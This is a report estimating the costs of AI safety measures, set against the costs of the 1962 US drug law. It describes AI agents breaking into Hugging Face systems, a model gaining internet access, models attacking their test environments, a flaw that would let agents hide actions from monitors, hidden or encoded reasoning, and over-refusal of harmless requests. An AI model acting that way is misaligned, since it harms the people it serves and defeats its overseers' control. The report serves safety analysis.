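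A useful drug can still add little to the ones doctors already have. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, argued that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues reply that experts don't agree on which drugs are important, and that most academic lists show a decline. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 took 20% of the market, while those introduced in 1967–71 took 5.5%. The number of new drugs fell about as steeply, so the drugs that were never introduced probably wouldn't have sold unusually poorly. Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, though, because companies promote some drugs much harder than others.

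Peltzman estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. In return, they saved at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. He compared the net effect to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. That figure mostly measures what patients lost because some drugs never reached them, and it excludes what companies paid to comply.

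### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues estimated what companies paid by comparing the United States with Britain. Thalidomide had harmed British children, and from 1963 Britain also reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, but it didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Other possible reasons for the American decline, such as a shortage of promising ideas or greater caution among doctors and companies after thalidomide, should have affected both countries.

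For each country, Grabowski and colleagues calculated how many new drugs its laboratories discovered per dollar the industry had spent on research about five years earlier. Inverting this ratio gives the research spending per new drug, here in millions of 1963 dollars.

| | United States | Britain | US cost relative to Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 times |
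| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 times |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 | 2.1 times |

By the late 1960s, the cost had risen about sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The cost of American research had more than doubled relative to British research, and the timing suggests the law was the cause. The gap widened straight after 1962, then narrowed in the early 1970s when Britain began to require proof of effectiveness. American companies were also doing more research in Britain by then, which may explain part of the narrowing.

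For a more careful estimate, Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the law, new drugs per research dollar would have fallen as fast in the United States as in Britain, by about 15% a year. They then measured the extra drop after 1962. In one version, it was 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, so the law multiplied the cost per drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. In another version, which measured the law's strictness by the FDA's average approval time, the factor was about 1.9. Their overall range is 1.8 to 2.3, which means the law added 80–130% to the cost of developing a drug.

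They meant this estimate to be cautious. It treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and many British companies had to satisfy the FDA as well. But the British data begin in 1960, so nobody can check whether costs in the two countries moved together before the law. The comparison is still better than relying on American data alone. Martin Baily, using an earlier model of American data, attributed the decline there to both the law and a shortage of new ideas. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the shortage of ideas no longer had a detectable effect.

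### What a new drug costs now

Recent estimates of the cost of a new drug run from about $700 million to more than $2.5 billion, partly because they count different things. Most drugs in development never reach the market, and revenue from the successful ones has to cover the failures. Investors also expect a return on their money while a drug is being developed. The *cost of capital* is the annual return they could get from other investments of similar risk.

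| Estimate | Successful drug alone | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, mean (2013 dollars) | | $1,395m | $2,558m |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean (2018 dollars) | $173m | $516m | $879m |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean (2019 dollars) | $369m | | $1,310m |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median (2019 dollars) | $150m | | $708m |
| US biotech startups, median | | $304m | $874m |

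*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) bases its estimate on prices in clinical trial contracts. To include the cost of failures, it divides the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering that stage will reach the market. The last and largest trials before approval cost $89 million per drug, and about 58% of the drugs that enter them reach the market, so the cost per approved drug is about $154 million. Laboratory and animal work costs $12 million per drug, but 8.5% of drugs at that stage reach the market, so the cost per approved drug is almost as high, at $139 million.

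*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) uses the research spending that 268 companies reported in their public accounts to estimate that keeping one more patient in a trial for a month adds about $6,500 to a company's spending. It then counts the patient-months behind each of 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. A few drugs were extremely expensive, and leaving out two lowers the mean cost by about a quarter. The median is therefore a better guide to the cost of a typical drug, while the mean is better for estimating what the whole industry spends.

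The highest estimate in the table, $2.6 billion, comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. Mulcahy and colleagues point out that it relies on company cost figures that outsiders cannot check. The industry also uses high development costs to defend high prices. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, describes all three researchers as industry consultants. Grabowski also made the comparison with Britain, though the National Science Foundation, a government agency, supported that work. None of this proves the estimate wrong, but it is safer to treat it as the top of the range than as the typical cost.

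*R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed studies in which human trials make up 50–58% of the total. The percentage depends on the method of counting. In Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, trials before approval account for 68% of the spending on a successful drug but about 60% once failures are included, because so many drugs fail before reaching human trials. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 83%, but it counts all the money invested during the trial years, and startups may do less early research than large companies.

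### How delay becomes a cost

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a drug ten years before it can sell it. If the cost of capital is 11% a year, the drug has to bring in $284 million just to make up for that spending. In general, an amount C spent t years before approval costs

C × (1 + r)^t,

where r is the cost of capital. DiMasi and colleagues used a rate of 10.5%, and their $1,395 million grows to $2,558 million if the company spends the average dollar about six years before approval. The choice of rate matters a good deal. Mulcahy and colleagues' mean is $1.18 billion at 6%, $1.31 billion at 8.1% and $1.51 billion at 11%.

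The formula can also estimate the cost of the slower approvals of the 1960s. Even if a company ran no extra tests, waiting another 20 months after finishing its trials would have raised the total cost of development by 10% at an annual rate of 6%, or by 18% at 10.5%.

The FDA's review is now shorter, at about 16 months in Sertkaya and colleagues' model, but the trials take much longer. A drug takes about seven years to go from its first human trial to approval, or nearly ten including laboratory work. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the whole process took two and a half years in the mid-1950s and eight by 1970. Drug patents expire after a fixed period, so longer trials also leave a company fewer years to sell the drug without competition. By comparison, alignment work delayed GPT-3 by about nine months, according to Leike.

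Patients are also harmed when an effective drug reaches them late, and none of these figures include that harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's questions to recent policy, finds that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". A pandemic is an extreme case, and delay does much less harm when doctors already have a good treatment.

### How much of the cost the law causes

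Companies would test drugs on people even if no law required it, because a dangerous drug can ruin a company's reputation and lead to expensive lawsuits. In the 1970s, an Eli Lilly scientist argued that these risks would have led companies to adopt newer and costlier safety tests anyway. Buyers also want evidence. By 1971, California and Illinois had lists, chosen by expert committees, of drugs that their public assistance programmes would normally pay for. Mulcahy and colleagues note that companies also run trials to support their marketing or to find new uses for a drug, and their cost estimate includes some of these trials.

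Grabowski and colleagues' estimate of an 80–130% overhead suggests that the law accounted for 44–57% of the total cost of drug development in the decade after 1962. The share could be lower today if doctors and insurers have come to expect more evidence. If human trials are 60% of the cost and companies would run half of them without the law, the law accounts for 30%. A reasonable range is therefore 30–57% of the total cost, or an overhead of 43–130%.

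This overhead applies only to development, which is only part of the price of a drug. Sertkaya and colleagues report that the industry's research spending rose from 11.9% of sales in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019. If the law causes 30–57% of that spending, it cost 5–10% of sales in 2019. Research spending doesn't include the return that investors need, which Sertkaya and colleagues estimate raises the cost of developing a drug by a factor of about 1.7. The last row of this table applies that factor to the whole industry.

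| Cost of the law compared with | Law's share | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing a drug | 30–57% | 43–130% |
| Drug sales, counting research spending only | 5–10% | 6–11% |
| Drug sales, also counting the return to investors | 9–17% | 10–21% |

The last row is the closest to a price overhead, but it is a rough estimate because it applies an effect from the 1960s to a much larger modern industry and assumes that the law affects all research spending equally. Still, a rule can double the cost of developing a product while raising its price by far less.

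### Why companies could bear the cost

Every company that sells new drugs in the United States has to follow the same rules, wherever it is based. In the years after 1962, the FDA generally didn't accept foreign trials as proof that a drug was safe and effective, so a foreign company couldn't avoid the cost of US trials by testing its drugs in a cheaper country.

It is also illegal to sell a new drug without approval. This protects companies that run careful trials, because buyers can't easily tell a good drug from a bad one. The 16 doubtful drugs from 1960–62 started with about the same market share as other new drugs, at fairly similar prices, and then lost about 13% of that share each year. Without the approval requirement, a company that skipped its trials could therefore undercut a careful rival for several years before doctors noticed the difference. A rule on AI systems would protect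 careful developers in the same way only if it also kept untested systems off the market, including those from abroad.

Patents then let the company charge far more than the drug costs to make. Mulcahy and colleagues report that brand-name drugs in the United States cost more than twice as much as in other countries. Patients often pay only part of the bill, and the doctor who chooses the drug pays none of it, so a higher price drives away fewer customers than it would for a table saw. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that making it easier to sell generic drugs, the cheaper copies sold after patents expire, lowers prices but also discourages innovation. Consumers still gain overall, but companies have less reason to pay for further trials.

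The 1962 law's effect on profits is less clear. Peltzman concluded that it hadn't hurt drug producers. But Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972, well below the average return in manufacturing. Both could be right, because a company with successful older drugs would have faced fewer new competitors even as its own research became less profitable.

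Small companies had fewer resources, and many of them stopped trying to discover drugs. Trials are still more expensive for smaller companies. Mulcahy and colleagues found that companies outside the 20 largest spend about 38% more for each month a patient is in a trial.

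## What AI developers pay for safety now

Drug companies do most of their safety spending before a drug goes on sale. AI developers also spend on safety before release, but some of their costs continue for as long as customers use the model, because checking each output takes computing power. Researchers and developers have published figures for all three of Leike's taxes, on performance, development and time. The reported performance losses range from nothing to two thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests.

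### Capability lost in safety training

OpenAI's first version of InstructGPT, from 2022, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Leike recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Lin and colleagues later found that this method also harmed reading comprehension, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

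Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that the loss is greater for small models than for large ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits them with the first study of the alignment tax.

Newer experiments mostly use reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two different sets of refusals. In SafeChain, each refusal follows a long chain of reasoning, while in DirectRefusal it follows one short, fixed thought. They then tested the model on maths, science and 1,000 harmful questions it hadn't seen.

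Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the model's harmful answers but cut its accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before it was trained to reason. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when developers add safety training after reasoning training.

Huang's later work with Xie suggests that much of the loss comes from poor training data. Other models or people had written the refusals, and Xie and colleagues suspected that learning an unfamiliar style disrupts a model's reasoning. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the refusals in its own words before they trained it on them.

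| | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **s1.1-32B** before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| **s1.1-7B** before safety training | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| After DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| After DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 1.9% |

Rewriting the refusals reduced the loss in accuracy from 39 percentage points to 9, with almost no increase in harmful answers. It helped much less with another set of refusals, STAR-1, raising accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

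The two models' averages aren't directly comparable because the models were tested on different sets of reasoning tests, but both sets included MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. After DirectRefusal, the larger model's MATH500 score fell from 91.6% to 48.8% and the smaller model's from 81.4% to 10.2%, which fits the finding that small models lose more.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, almost avoided the loss by training for safety and reasoning at the same time. Each step of training changes the model's parameters slightly. Suppose the vector s is the change that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, so that s·r is negative, Sun and colleagues replace s with

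s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. The rest does not harm reasoning as long as each step is small.

The method was tested on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The average score on maths, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in the smallest model, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in the middle one, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 65.8% to 94.3%. A model with 671 billion parameters lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

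The 7-billion-parameter model got worse in two ways that these averages don't show. Its score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and it refused 47.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.7% before the training. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 22.3% with extra training on harmless requests, but the reasoning scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match. The researchers chose these requests to be confusing, so the model would refuse far fewer ordinary ones. Still, safety training can make a model less useful by causing refusals, even when its reasoning scores don't fall.

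The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. This looks right, given how much the loss varies with the training method.

None of these experiments measured how much extra inference compute would restore the lost accuracy, so we can't convert the losses into Leike's T%. They also mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only part of doing what its developers intend. The results are hard to apply to the largest commercial models, because a fair comparison needs a version without the safety training. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, as both its most aligned model and a large advance in cybersecurity. Astra may still have incurred a tax, since an unaligned version might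 have been even more capable.

### Screening requests and answers

Developers also check a model's work while customers are using it. Anthropic screens conversations with its model Claude using classifiers, which are models trained to tell permitted text from forbidden text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) announced a system in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

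Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they also increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in compute is large because a second model has to process every conversation. Anthropic estimates that even a fairly small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to compute when it screens requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

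Cunningham, Wei and their colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these costs "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Their judgement gives some support to Leike's earlier view that a tax above 10% is hard to sustain in a competitive market.

They then replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, which caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. Next they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks every conversation and passes about 10% of them to the large one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so together they use about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large one on every conversation. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further.

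The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the calculations Claude already does. It costs almost nothing because it reuses those calculations.

| System | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|
| Two classifiers, early 2025 | 23.7% |
| One classifier for request and answer | about 36% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | about 7% |
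| Probe, then large classifier and probe together | about 1% |

Anthropic published the first and last of these percentages. The middle two come from multiplying the first by the changes in cost that Cunningham and colleagues report. The 1% is the overhead on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model.

The final system was also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the first system. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. The overhead fell by a factor of more than twenty in about a year, whereas sulphur scrubbers took about twenty years to halve in cost. Software is much easier to rebuild than a power plant. Gooen's argument that developers can concentrate safety spending on the few dangerous cases applies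 well here, because a probe that uses little compute can roughly identify them.

### Who gets refused

The refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over everyone who uses Claude, and most of them never ask about dangerous chemistry. People who work on sensitive subjects are refused more often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so developers may have to choose between paying for more compute and refusing more of chemists' legitimate questions.

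Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether three of Anthropic's models would screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8 (83% against 76%), but far more of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but it refused no toxins either. A biologist whose work Sonnet 5 refuses gets no help from it on that task.

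### Monitoring what a model does

Many models can now use tools to run programs or visit websites, so a developer has to monitor their actions as well as their words. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. This percentage varies substantially with the kind of work.

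Like Anthropic's system, OpenAI's starts with cheap detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated systems, which check the model's reasoning and full sequence of actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious and staff can't rule out a real threat within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work.

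OpenAI uses the system for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for customers. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that summarises how leading developers screen their traffic, this monitoring uses a significant amount of compute.

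The 20% overhead applies only to monitored work. If a company monitored half of its inference compute, the overhead on all its inference would be 10%. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But the monitoring still reduces OpenAI's profit on each sale or leaves less compute for other work.

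Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% are overheads for different tasks. Anthropic's classifiers look for text about a few kinds of weapon. OpenAI's monitors must determine whether a long series of actions, each of which may look innocent, adds up to something the model isn't permitted to do. OpenAI's overhead may well fall, as Anthropic's did, when engineers improve the system. It could also rise, because a more capable model might be better at hiding what it is doing.

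### Functions kept from most customers

Some safety measures remove part of the product. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

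OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Customers who defend computer systems would get access later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published test results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate the capabilities of the version most customers can buy.

Extra compute can't restore the missing functions, so the sales OpenAI loses by withholding them would be a better measure of this tax. OpenAI has published no estimate of those lost sales. Most buyers probably lose nothing without the functions, but they could be a security company's main reason to buy Astra.

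OpenAI warned that its checks could also slow or stop other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. When a check interrupts work, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI acknowledged that it expected more delays and interruptions at launch than it ultimately wants.

### Staff and computing power before release

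A few years ago, Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Unlike most of the newer figures, his guess gives spending as a share of a known total.

Teaching a model to refuse takes very little computing power. Huang and colleagues safety-trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or one to two chip-hours. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce refusals. More careful training takes more computing power. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors to train a 671-billion-parameter model.

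Monitoring probably adds more to the development of a leading model. During reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of attempts, and OpenAI has to monitor those that use tools. The 20% overhead would add 10% to the total compute used to develop a model if monitored attempts made up half of that compute, and 2% if they made up a tenth. The true share is uncertain, so we can't say whether monitoring alone is a substantial development tax.

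Companies also pay when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says securing its research systems afterwards took substantial engineering work and came at "great cost", but it gave no figure.

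UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The cost is more than their salaries, because Anthropic also loses the improvements they would have made to its products. Moving 150 people would be a large change for a company with 1,000 working on capabilities, but a modest one for a company with 5,000.

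Some of this spending isn't strictly an alignment tax. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. These measures protect the public from thieves who would misuse the models, but they also protect Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in alignment would have good reason to pay for many of them.

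### The pauses of 2026

Alignment work normally delays a model's release by some months, as it did for GPT-3. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work that was planned or under way.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
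| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The summer pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in and the discovery that Astra might be dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own safety rules then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Smaller training runs continued during the two-week pause, but on 18 August a significant number of other projects were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

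In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

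Three days before training resumed, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a finished model costs more than delaying a training run, because the company has already paid for the training and gets no sales from it. But OpenAI loses less than an owner who abandons a half-built reactor, because it can still study the model and use what it learns in the next one.

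Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News.

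These delays are modest relative to development time. If a company develops a new model every year, a six-week delay adds about 12%, and OpenAI's two general pauses, 25 days in all, add about 7%. If a new model takes six months, the percentages double. All of these are well below the extra 50% that Yudkowsky expected a careful project to need. They may also overstate the delay, because both companies continued smaller experiments in the meantime.

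In a race, though, a delay of a few weeks can matter more than it appears to when expressed as a percentage. In the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Anthropic could perhaps withstand this better than most, since it had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

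No law forced either company to stop, so these pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes accept delays voluntarily, but only weak evidence that they will keep doing so. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Three months later it did slow down, but on terms it could set and change itself. Competitors deciding whether to pause can't rely on that as they could on a rule that applied to everyone.

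### Whether the present safeguards are enough

These figures are the costs of the safety methods developers use today. They are a good guide to the cost of aligning more capable systems only if those methods keep working, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives reason to doubt that they will.

OpenAI made progress. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in if it had applied them to its research.

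But the September incident happened a month after OpenAI described its stricter monitoring and isolation, and the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra arose within weeks of the announcement that it was the company's most aligned model. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

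A monitor can only catch misbehaviour once the model attempts it, so better monitoring would not solve the whole problem. OpenAI says its monitors cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase, and that it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never set the monitors off.

Leike expected the present training methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people recognising a good answer. If a model writes a program too complex for anyone to check, people may reward it just for looking right. Developers would then have to pay for other AI systems to help with the checking, and for making sure those systems are trustworthy. We can infer almost nothing about that cost from the 1% overhead of screening text about weapons.

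## What safer AI designs and proposed rules might cost

Monitors and classifiers watch a model from outside. Some researchers want to build the AI system differently, so that people can read its inner workings, follow its reasoning, or prove that it will stay within set limits. Such designs might keep working when a model becomes too capable for people to check its answers. Small experiments have found that two of these approaches can each more than double the compute a system needs: models with readable inner workings, and guardrails that predict the effects of each action. The cost of the other designs is still disputed.

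### Models that people can read inside

A language model is a network of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, and parameters called weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, almost none of the weights are zero. Each neuron affects many others and takes part in unrelated calculations, so it is very hard to work out what any one neuron does.

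At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with far fewer connections than usual (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail the task. The part that remained, called a "circuit", was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects whether it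 is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit shows why this kind of knowledge might be worth paying for. The model judges how deeply one list sits inside another by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this structure that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. The same method also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

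The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In Leike's terms, that is an alignment tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. This rough range comes from very small models trained only on Python, so it may not hold for a commercial system. But Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones in ability.

Much of the difficulty comes from the chips. An AI chip is fast because it multiplies large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A few nonzero weights scattered among thousands of zeros don't form solid blocks, so the chip has to either process the zeros as well or use the slower units. A chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight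 to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic. Better training methods might considerably reduce the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, since many neurons in the present models stop doing anything useful, but the hardware problem would remain.

People also have to interpret the circuits. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. A more capable model would have enormous circuits, and developers would probably need other AI systems to interpret them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) moves in that direction by looking for an explanation of each weight separately. It finds one for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. The models were again small, and the dense one used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million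 parameters.

A developer might get some of the benefit without selling a sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate internal signals between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. Customers would still use the dense model at its normal running cost, and the sparse one would add only to the development tax. The results are preliminary, and a sparse model built to explain deception would help explain only that part of the dense model's behavior.

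### Reasoning that people can read

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of trouble. OpenAI has used the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep that reasoning readable.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways a model's reasoning could stop being readable. The model might reason internally without writing anything down, or it might write in a code that looks harmless or meaningless to people. If either method were more efficient than plain language, a developer who insisted on plain language would have to use more compute for the same work. For example, if a model that reasons in words uses 150 units of compute on a task and an equally capable one that reasons silently uses 100, the tax is 50%.

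There is no established figure for how much developers give up by having their models reason in text. The loss is probably small today, because leading models already reason this way, but it would grow if somebody found a better alternative. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good may also teach it to hide the bad parts, so a developer may have to avoid training on the reasoning even when doing so would improve the product's performance.

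Less strict requirements could keep the cost down. The *Roadmap* argues that the written reasoning doesn't have to match the model's real thinking exactly, and that silent reasoning is acceptable on tasks that aren't dangerous. A developer would then need readable reasoning only where a model could do serious harm. A second AI system might also translate hidden reasoning back into words, although running it would take compute too.

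*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern AI systems while they are running, notes that models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. An outside monitor also may not see the full reasoning. Anthropic can return Claude's raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI shows only summaries, for safety reasons. The alternative is to monitor the model's internal activity directly, but no company gives outsiders access to that through its API.

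### Proving that a system is safe

Testing can't prove that an AI model will never misbehave. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, which has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

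One of their examples is an AI system that decides whether a laboratory may manufacture a genetic sequence. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. For every sequence, the system would have to verify that the risk was below a cautious limit.

Most of the cost is in the first two parts. Nobody has a complete model of how molecules cause disease, and a household robot would need a model of many different homes and the people in them. Terms such as "harm" and "cause" also need exact definitions. Finding the proofs may take a lot of compute, but checking them takes little. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code would be enough to check them.

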